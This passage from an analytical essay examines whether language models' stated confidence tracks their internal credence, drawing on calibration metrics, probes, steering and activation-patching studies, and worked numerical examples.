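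A policy can be calibrated without being coherent, because a calibration check doesn't compare related claims. If 70% of the claims in the test set are true, a policy that reports 0.7 for everything passes the check. But it would give 0.7 both to "Stockholm hosted the Games" and to "Stockholm did not host the Games", although the two probabilities must add up to 1.

Matta and colleagues also trained a model to be more coherent by penalizing it when its probabilities allowed a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that each look fair by those probabilities but together guarantee a loss. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to "Stockholm" and 0.6 to "Stockholm or London". By these probabilities, it is fair to buy for 70 cents a ticket worth a dollar if Stockholm hosted the Games, and to sell for 60 cents a ticket worth a dollar if either city did. A bettor who does both loses at least 10 cents whatever the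 truth is. This training improved coherence more than training on the Brier loss did, including on questions unlike the training data.

Verbal confidence is also inconsistent when the request for it is rephrased. Besides the five labels and the number from 0 to 100, Ghosh and colleagues let the models choose between answering and passing. The rank correlations between pairs of these three formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass earned nothing, so answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated at least 90% confidence.

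If the readings are incoherent, the model's credences may be incoherent, or the tester may just be measuring them badly. Coherence also isn't sufficient for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein note that the property of being believed by most Westerners satisfies much the same logical constraints as truth, so a probe could detect that property instead.

Uniformity requires one representation, read in one way, to work across subjects. Probes have a mixed record on this. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had identified true statements with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Seo and colleagues' probe of Llama's errors was also much less accurate on subjects absent from its training data. Agreement is easier to apply uniformly, since testers can compute it in the same way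 for any question whose answers they can compare. But the result may not always mean the same thing, because high agreement can come from knowledge in one subject and from a shared misconception in another.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

The criterion of use requires the model to rely on the candidate as it would on a belief when it decides what to output. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by checking whether confidence affects a model's decision to abstain. They had four models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and separately asked each model how confident it was in its answers. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain.

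GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its calibrated token probability from the first round best predicted when it abstained, with an effect about ten times that of the question's difficulty or subject matter. Verbal confidence and token probability correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, and in all four models each helped predict abstention even when the other was known.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, which normally abstained 28% of the time. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised abstention to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

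The steering clearly controlled abstention, but it may not have done so by changing a credence. The researchers derived the steering pattern by comparing questions where the best answer was much more probable than the abstention option with questions where the margin was small, so the pattern could encode an inclination to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving between the abstention option and the real answers. Because the model chose the most probable option, that movement is almost the same thing as the decision it is supposed to explain.

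Behavior also depends on more than belief. In another part of the experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold, which they varied. When its calibrated token probability was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%. GPT-4o may have had a credence of 0.8 and been much more cautious than its instructions required, or it may have followed the instructions and had a credence of about 0.46. Its choices fit both explanations, so a tester can't infer its credence from them without already knowing how it uses that credence to decide.

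The activations just before Gemma's answer explained 39% of the variance in verbal confidence and 58% of the variance in calibrated token probability. Once the researchers had the activations, knowing one of these measures hardly helped them predict the other. They conclude that both are incomplete readings of a richer internal state. That state might be the best place to look for a credence, but it consists of thousands of numbers, and someone still has to specify which combination of them is the model's degree of confidence.

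### Predicting commitment better than correctness

Kumaran's June 2026 experiment suggests that the candidate that does best on accuracy may not be the one most closely tied to behavior. In the first stage, a model answers a question and then separately rates its confidence, with no mention of abstaining in the prompts. In the second stage, the model sees its earlier answer and either commits to it, knowing a fictitious user will receive it, or says "I don't know."

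For each confidence signal, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for predicting whether the model would commit and another for predicting whether the answer was correct. Subtracting the second from the first gives what he calls the decision–truth gap. He tested the four models that didn't reason first on two question sets. Across these eight combinations, the gap for verbal confidence on the ten-level scale ranged from +0.05 to +0.26, with a median of +0.13. The median for calibrated token probabilities was only +0.02. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern in verbal confidence, with a median gap of +0.16 and a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations.

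A gap like this doesn't show that verbal confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. If a model commits whenever its estimate is above some threshold, the estimate will predict the decision almost perfectly. It can't predict correctness as well, because some likely answers are wrong and some unlikely ones are right.

Kumaran therefore used a straight-line fit to predict verbal confidence from the calibrated token probability, subtracted the prediction, and tested what was left, called the residual. He also did the reverse, testing the part of the calibrated token probability that a straight-line fit could not predict from verbal confidence. The table gives the median results over the eight combinations.

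| Signal | Decision–truth gap | Residual AUROC, commitment | Residual AUROC, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | +0.13 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Calibrated token probability | +0.02 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The residual of verbal confidence still predicted whether the model would commit, but predicted correctness no better than chance. In some combinations it did worse than chance, meaning that among answers with similar token probabilities, those with higher verbal confidence were more often wrong. The residual of the token probability predicted both commitment and correctness. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence is mainly a sign of readiness to commit, not a noisy estimate of correctness.

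Kumaran argues that if verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate, the residual would be noise and would predict neither outcome. But this holds only if the noise affects the stated confidence alone. Suppose the model is overconfident in some answers because a name looks familiar. This would raise its stated confidence and make it more likely to commit, without making the answer more likely to be right. The residual would then look as it does in the table, although the model would be reporting and acting on a sincere belief that was partly wrong. Kumaran grants that a subjective estimate can count as confidence without matching the truth.

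His results are therefore compatible with verbal confidence being close to the model's credence. Someone who thinks a credence is mainly a guide to action could prefer verbal confidence, just as someone who cares most about accuracy would prefer token probabilities.

Internal measurements of Gemma 4 31B don't rule out either verbal confidence or token probability as the model's credence. Just after the model answered, and before it saw the second-stage prompt, a probe on its activations predicted whether it would commit with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness at the same stage reached only 0.66, and the two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the activations. When Kumaran steered the model towards low confidence, along the part of the verbal-confidence pattern that the token-probability pattern didn't share, the model abstained more often. Steering along the part specific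 to token probability also changed abstention, so both signals meet the criterion of use to some extent.

### Measuring and training faithfulness

Researchers who study faithful calibration usually decide by definition which quantity counts as the model's credence. Yona and colleagues define a model's intrinsic uncertainty as its chance of giving a conflicting answer. If a faithful model says it is confident, a user can expect the same answer on asking again, whether or not that answer is true. Under this definition, a confident and consistent error is an honest mistake. They argue that faithfulness is more achievable than eliminating errors because it depends only on the model's internal state, not on how that state relates to the world.

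Their usual measure, cMFG, scores each statement as 1 minus the gap between its decisiveness and the model's internal confidence, as in the first section. It estimates internal confidence from agreement among sampled answers, then averages the scores at each level of internal confidence and weights the levels equally. Without equal weighting, a model that was internally confident about nearly everything could score high just by always sounding sure.

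Even so, a model can score fairly well when its wording doesn't track its confidence at all. If internal confidence covers the whole range from 0 to 1, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, but one whose decisiveness is always 0.5 scores 0.75. If agreement in the thousand questions equals the credence and the stated probability is treated as the decisiveness, a constant report of 0.7 scores 0.80, the topic report 0.87 and the credence report 1.

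Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models directly on this kind of agreement. They use a refined measure, cMFG*, because cMFG gives biased estimates for models whose internal confidence covers only a limited range. In training, a model writes several responses to a question and attaches a confidence to each sentence. The target for that confidence is based on agreement among sampled responses. The reward is higher when the stated confidence is closer to the target, and it also includes terms for correctness, calibration and format.

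The model also has to predict what share of its confidence scores will fall close to their targets. If a response is more faithful than average, the training algorithm multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + Z, where Z is 1 minus the squared error of that prediction. A model that predicts 90% when the true share is 50% has a Z of 0.84, so the multiplier is 1.84 instead of the maximum of 2.

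The table shows averages over ten question sets. The Brier loss here compares the models' internal confidence with correctness, not their stated confidence.

| Model | cMFG* | Brier loss of internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained for faithfulness | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, also rewarded for self-prediction | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.54 | 0.31 |
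| Qwen3-8B, trained for faithfulness | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, also rewarded for self-prediction | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, prompted to be faithful | 0.70 | 0.15 |

With self-prediction, both small models became more faithful than Gemini-3.1-Pro, although Gemini's internal confidence was a better guide to correctness. Adding self-prediction made Llama more faithful but made its internal confidence a worse guide to correctness.

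Training a model's stated confidence to match the agreement among its answers can also change that agreement. If the model starts giving more uniform answers, a high stated confidence that used to be unfaithful becomes faithful. The reward also can't ensure that stated confidence depends on the internal state, since a model could learn which kinds of question it answers inconsistently and report lower confidence on those.

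There is also some doubt about which version of a model its reports should be faithful to. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that a model's uncertainty is well calibrated after its initial training on text, and that later training to make it helpful and safe degrades this signal. They suggest that the earlier version often best captures what the model knows. Liu and colleagues sample from the finished model, so they measure the later version's uncertainty.

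### Different verdicts on the same reports

Suppose the model states 0.9 confidence on half of the thousand questions and 0.5 on the other half, and the agreement among its answers to each question matches its stated confidence. A probe that detects only the topic gives 0.82 for history and 0.58 for chemistry. The token probability at the end of the model's reasoning is always 0.99.

| Stand-in for credence | Correlation with the reports | Average gap from the reports |
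|---|---|---|
| Agreement among answers | 1 | 0 |
| Probe that reads the topic | 0.6 | 0.128 |
| Final token probability | none, since it never varies | 0.29 |

A tester who relies on agreement would conclude that the model reports its credence exactly. With the probe, the tester would conclude that the reports track the credence loosely, and with token probabilities, that the model is nearly certain even when it reports varying levels of confidence.

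Measures of credence can disagree almost as much in real models. In Gani and colleagues' test, QwQ-32B's stated confidence was close to its credence if token probabilities are the right measure, but well below it if hidden states are.

Testing for causal tracking still requires choosing a stand-in for credence, because the experimenter needs to know which part of the internal state to change. In Gemma 3 27B, the steering patterns for verbal confidence and token probability were so similar that Kumaran did not try to separate their effects. Steering that model along either pattern would also change the other signal, so an experimenter couldn't tell which of them had changed the report.

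## Whether tracking and ignoring are sharply distinct

When a model's reports get the best possible score, a tester can't tell from the reports alone how the model produced them, because all policies that reach that score on the same information give the same reports. The tester therefore needs a stand-in for credence.

### Same score, same reports

Suppose two policies have the same information, I, about each answer, and both reach the lowest expected loss under a strictly proper score. By the earlier proof of the best report, both must report E[Y | I], except perhaps in cases with probability zero, so they give the same number on almost every question. A policy that has access only to outside evidence also gives the same number on almost every question as the best policy that has access to the credence too, if their expected losses are equal.

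Two policies with equal scores can still report different confidence levels if those scores fall short of the best. On the thousand questions, a policy that always reports 0.1 more than the credence has a Brier loss of 0.18, and so does one that always reports 0.1 less, although their reports differ by 0.2 on every answer.

Near the best score, the reports have to be close on average. A report's excess Brier loss is its average squared distance from the best report. If two policies have excess losses of ε₁ and ε₂, then

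average of (R₁ − R₂)² ≤ (√ε₁ + √ε₂)².

If each policy has an excess of 0.0004, the bound is 0.0016. The policies could then differ by 0.04 on every answer, or they could agree on 99 answers in 100 and report 0.7 and 0.3 on the remaining one, where the best report is 0.5.

Policies with identical reports can still differ in how they produce them and in what they would report if conditions changed. Suppose R(x, c) is the report on question x when the credence is c. The topic and credence policies that tied in training give different values for R(history, 0.5). Training never included a history question with a credence of 0.5, but new questions might produce that combination, or an experimenter might produce it by changing the credence inside the network.

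### Four test cases

Reporting confidence from a table of accuracy by topic is the clearest case of ignoring credence. As shown earlier, the reports of 0.82 and 0.58 for the two topics track the credence statistically but not causally. If both topics had the same mix of high and low credence, the reports would not track it statistically either. This holds whether the table is in a separate program or in the model's own weights.

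A model can also copy its reported confidence from an outside predictor. Suppose a second language model reads each question and answer, estimates the chance that the answer is right, and puts that number in the prompt for the first model to repeat. The first model's reports may track its credence closely across questions, but they don't track it causally, because changing the credence wouldn't change the number in the prompt.

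The distinction is less clear if the outside predictor reads the model's activations. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) describes such a system. A probe reads the activations just before the model answers and estimates its chance of success. In a separate run, the model rates its confidence while a program steers its activations, at a strength chosen to make the model state the probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, this reduced Mistral-7B's ECE from 0.351 to 0.033. If the probe reads the credence, changing the credence in the first run would change the report in the second. The report would then causally track the credence by the definition used here, even though the link passes through a program outside the model.

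In the next case, training has given the model an internal estimate of whether its answer is right, and the model uses this estimate both to state its confidence and to decide whether to abstain. The report tracks the estimate in both senses, so it also tracks the model's credence in both senses if the estimate is that credence. If the credence is something else, such as the token probability, the report may track it only statistically.

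Real models may have a state somewhat like this. *The Value Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in Qwen3's activations that affects both its reports and its reasoning. The researchers gave the model 400 unfinished solutions to competition math problems and asked whether the answer would be correct. Steering the model one way along this direction made it say "yes" more often. When they inverted the question, the same steering made it say "yes" less often, so it hadn't just become more agreeable. Steering also changed whether the model backtracked while solving problems.

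Finally, a model might reach its answers in two ways but report confidence based on only one of them. Suppose it recalls 500 of its thousand answers from memory and works out the other 500 by elimination. In each group, half the answers have a credence of 0.9 and half 0.5, and these credences are calibrated. The report depends only on the strength of recall, so it is 0.9 or 0.5 for recalled answers and 0.7 for the others. The reports are calibrated, their Brier loss is 0.19, and their correlation with the credence is 0.71. Changing the credence changes the report for recalled answers but not for the rest.

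| Source of the report | Statistical tracking | Causal tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Table of accuracy by topic | yes, if topic predicts credence | no |
| Outside predictor that reads only text | yes, if its estimates vary with credence | no |
| Self-prediction that also governs abstention | yes, if it varies with credence | yes, if it is the credence |
| One of two answer routes | yes, but imperfectly | only for answers from that route |

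Actual models don't seem to divide neatly into routes, but there is evidence that the process that produces an answer differs from the one that evaluates it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and then judged its own answers, accepting 68% of the wrong ones. Its stated confidence helped predict which wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.737), and a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted this better (0.958), but token probabilities did not help (0.481).

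The stated confidence therefore seems to depend more on the evaluation than on the signal that produced the answer, and it leaves out some of the information in the evaluation.

### The case against a sharp line

One could accept all these verdicts and still doubt that tracking and ignoring are sharply distinct. One reason is that a report can mix its sources in any proportion. Suppose a policy reports wC + (1 − w)T, where C is the credence, T is the model's accuracy in that topic, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. If an experimenter raises the credence by 0.1 while holding the question fixed, the report rises by 0.1w. The table shows the results for the thousand questions.

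| Weight on credence (w) | Correlation with credence | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.1956 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.1844 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.1764 |
| 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.1716 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1700 |

No weight w between 0 and 1 is a natural place for tracking to begin. If a report ignored the credence only when w was exactly zero, hardly any real model would count as ignoring its credence, because almost any change to a network's activations probably shifts its output a little.

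The next premise is that a state may be a credence because of what it does, regardless of what it was computed from. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use reflects this idea. They imagine a model advising someone who has to go out in the rain. If pushing the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes the model recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

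A state that predicts correctness and guides action might qualify as a credence. Suppose the model with the topic table stores 0.82 for history questions and 0.58 for chemistry questions, reports that number, and abstains whenever it is below 0.7, so that it answers every history question and no chemistry question. On this view, 0.82 and 0.58 may be its real credences, and the signal with values 0.9 and 0.5 a by-product that the model never uses. The policy that seemed to ignore the model's credence would then be reporting it exactly.

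The last premise is that training may change the credence along with the report, because it adjusts weights that other parts of the computation also use. A model might at first report 0.7 while its credence is still 0.9, and later come to have a credence of 0.7, which would make the same report honest.

If all three premises are right, there may be no definite answer to whether a report tracks the model's credence. The main reply is that an experimenter can still change a particular internal state and measure how much the report depends on it. In the mixture, for example, w is a definite quantity even though no value of it marks the start of tracking.

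The functional-role objection changes which state the experimenter should test, but the test still has a result. The objection also doesn't show that every state that guides abstention is a credence. An estimate of the model's average accuracy on a topic, for example, plays only part of a credence's role. If a user shows the model a reliable document confirming that Stockholm hosted the 1912 Games, the model's credence in that answer should rise, but its average accuracy on history questions stays the same. That average also gives no reason to consider "Stockholm" more probable than "London".

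Researchers can also measure how strongly a state guides action. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain below various confidence thresholds, then estimated how much weight each model gave its calibrated token probability relative to the threshold. The ratio was 1.8 for GPT-4o, meaning that a rise of one percentage point in the probability offset a rise of 1.8 points in the threshold. It was 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B, where a ratio of 1 would mean equal weight.

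An experimenter can run the same test before and after further training. Miao and Ungar took steering patterns from models that had only had their initial training on text and applied them to versions later trained to follow instructions. For the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, the average stated confidence was 87.8% without steering. The strongest downward steering reduced it to 11.4%, and the strongest upward steering raised it to 95.8%. The pattern therefore still controlled the reports after further training, though it may not have represented the same thing in both versions.

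### A stored state that the report reads

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* measured this kind of dependence in several ways, mostly in Gemma 3 27B. The model was given a trivia question with its own earlier answer, then rated its confidence by choosing one of ten classes. The experiments tested whether the model computed its confidence only when asked or had already stored it by then. The steering results suggested that the model had stored it at the line break just after the answer. The request for a rating came later in the prompt, so it couldn't have affected what was stored there, because each position can draw only on the text up to that point.

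The researchers then tested whether this state was enough to restore a confident report. They replaced the input for every answer token with an average from other trials, which reduced the model's confidence from high to the lowest class. They then put the original activations back at a single position and layer, a method called patching. Patching the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while patching the next position recovered none.

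In another experiment, they swapped the line-break activations between trials, leaving the question and answer unchanged. Activations from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating in a high-confidence trial, and the reverse swap raised the rating in the low-confidence trial. Both effects were larger than the disruption from swaps between trials with similar confidence.

They also blocked attention, the mechanism that lets one position draw information from earlier ones. With a short prompt, when they stopped the final position, which produces the rating, from reading the line break, about 21% of the ratings changed. Stopping it from reading the question and answer directly changed about 10%, roughly the same as blocking an irrelevant position. The model therefore seems to retrieve an evaluation it has already made rather than make a new one when asked.

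These experiments are strong evidence that the report causally depends on the stored state, but weaker evidence that the state is a credence. Low-confidence trials probably involved obscure subjects more often, and the researchers matched the swapped trials only for length. If the model had looked up its accuracy by topic and stored it at the line break, swapping activations between history and chemistry trials would also have changed the reports.

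The patching experiment counts against a pure topic table, because removing the answer while keeping the question destroyed the confidence. But a meaningless answer might lower confidence for many reasons. A more direct test would swap activations between two attempts at the same question, one that answered "Stockholm" and one that answered "London".

The study also found that probes could read confidence from the position after the line break but that steering there had no effect, so a probe alone can't settle the matter.

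### Separate directions for confidence and accuracy

Miao and Ungar asked how the activations behind a confidence report relate to those that predict accuracy. They trained one probe to predict accuracy, using activations from a prompt that asked the model only to solve a problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, its readings correlated at 0.80 with how often the model solved each problem over 50 attempts. They trained another probe to predict stated confidence, using a prompt that asked the model to rate, without attempting the problem, its chance of solving it.

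The two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the activations. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.04 in every layer. When Miao and Ungar compared ten directions for each quantity, the average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as for random sets. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with at least 96% of its predictive power.

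Two quantities can be related even when their directions are perpendicular. Suppose a network's state consists of two numbers, with one probe reading the first and another reading the second. The probes' directions are perpendicular, but if the numbers rise and fall together across questions, the readings will be highly correlated. Miao and Ungar checked for this and found only modest correlations, at most 0.40 even for the most closely related combinations of the two sets of directions.

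Perpendicularity also does not rule out a causal link, because a later layer could use the accuracy signal to set the confidence signal. To test this, an experimenter would have to steer along the accuracy direction and see whether the stated confidence changed, but Miao and Ungar steered only along the confidence direction. On mathematics problems, their steering moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%.

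This steering may not have changed a credence. The researchers derived the pattern by asking the same questions under eleven versions of the prompt, most of which specified how cautious or confident the model should be. One instructed it to assign a confidence below 20 to most problems. Comparing responses to the same question removes differences in topic and difficulty, but it may also remove differences in credence, since instructing the model to state a low number needn't lower its credence that it will succeed. The pattern might therefore control only the number the model outputs.

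*Unsure but Certain* (2026) comes closer to the missing experiment. It tested diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many tokens together instead of writing them one by one. Steering the models along a direction that predicts correctness slightly changed the probability they gave to their own answers, more than random steering of the same size did. The steering had no detectable effect on the probability of the right answer. So a signal that predicts correctness can affect at least one measure of confidence, though this experiment didn't test stated confidence.

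### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies' measurements are compatible, though their descriptions of stated confidence seem to disagree. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* describes it as the result of a sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar describe it as a failure to read out the model's information about its accuracy. A report can depend on a stored evaluation that contains only some of the network's information about whether the answer is right. In Gemma, for instance, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, which is better than chance but far from perfect.

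The studies also measured confidence at different times. Gemma rated an answer it had already given, and the stored evaluation appeared only after that answer. Miao and Ungar's models rated their chance of solving a problem they hadn't yet attempted. Their models also had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with Gemma's 27 billion. A direct comparison would have to use the same model and look for the accuracy direction both before and after it answers.

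Kumaran's later experiment on Gemma 4 31B makes a conflict less likely. Activations just after the answer predicted whether the model would commit to it, and the directions for commitment and correctness were nearly perpendicular. Kumaran claims only that the verbal report and the later decision reflect a shared internal state, not that the report causes the decision. A report can therefore depend on a state stored after the answer even if that state is mostly about something other than correctness. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) likewise cites both studies to support its method, which assumes that information about correctness is partly separable from expressed confidence.

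The relation between confidence and accuracy may also change with the prompt. In a second comparison, Miao and Ungar computed a direction for each in Qwen2.5-7B by taking the difference in average activations between high and low cases. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions were partly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt also asked it to solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63.

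They attribute this reversal to interference from reasoning. But the prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations before the model had written anything, so written reasoning can't have caused the reversal. Whatever the cause, a finding that a model's reports track a signal under one prompt may not hold under another.

Whether the two studies show tracking depends on which internal state counts as the credence. If it is the evaluation stored after the answer, Gemma's reports track it causally. If it is the signal that best predicts accuracy, Miao and Ungar's models seem to track it only weakly, if at all, and nobody has tested whether that link is causal.

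### What a partial effect means

Patching the line break restored 24.3% of Gemma's lost confidence, but that isn't the share of the report that comes from the stored state. The patch restored one position at one layer, while the damage from the missing answer kept spreading through the rest of the network. The percentage would have changed if the patch had been at another layer or the answer had been damaged in another way.

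Redundancy can make a state look less important than it is. Suppose a network stores two copies of its credence and the report can use either. Deleting one copy has no effect, even though the report depends entirely on the credence. Something like this happened in Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Patching and swapping the activations just after its answer changed its confidence, but replacing them with an average had no more effect than a control. Researchers found much the same information near the end of the model's written reasoning, so it could probably have used that instead.

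Gemma also had more than one route from its answer to its report. With the full ten-class prompt, 50% of the ratings changed when the researchers blocked every later position from reading the last answer token, and 20% changed when they let only the line break read it. So the line break could carry much of the information, but not all of it. Blocking only the direct link from the line break to the final position had no effect with this longer prompt, presumably because the information could travel through the many tokens in between.

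The effects of separate interventions don't have to add up, either. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of two small models that inflate their stated confidence. They replaced a wrong answer in the prompt with the right one and changed nothing else. They used the cases where this made the model less confident to trace which components had pushed it toward high numbers over low ones. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of that push toward high numbers.

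They also disabled the ten most important components in Qwen2.5-3B, first one at a time and then together. The separate reductions in the preference for high numbers summed to about 20.3, but disabling all ten together reduced it by only 8.5. The components share pathways, so adding the separate reductions counts some of the same influence several times.

The mediation analysis by Kumaran and colleagues has a similar complication. It attributed 67% of the effect of steering on abstention to shifts in token probabilities and 26% to a change in the rule that turns those probabilities into decisions. The estimated direct effect was another 39% of the total. The three parts add up to more than 100% because the statistical model is nonlinear.

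A partial effect is best read as the result of a specific intervention, not as the share of the report that comes from the credence. If the effect is clearly larger than in a suitable control, the report depends on the credence to some extent. Estimating how much requires comparing the effect with how much reports usually differ between the same two credence levels. Suppose reports average 0.9 when the credence is 0.9 and 0.5 when it is 0.5. If lowering the credence from 0.9 to 0.5 on the same question lowers the report by 0.3, then three-quarters of the usual 0.4 difference depends on the credence under those conditions. The rest presumably comes from evidence that varies with the credence across questions.

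Greater dependence on an internal state doesn't always improve calibration. Zhao and colleagues replaced the output of ten components in Llama-3.2-3B with the same average for every question, so those components no longer gave the confidence report any information about the particular answer. On PopQA, the model's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.018 and its Brier loss from 0.495 to 0.161. Moderately steering the same components, which shifted their output without overwriting it, gave a higher ECE than replacement did (0.063) but a lower Brier loss (0.146).
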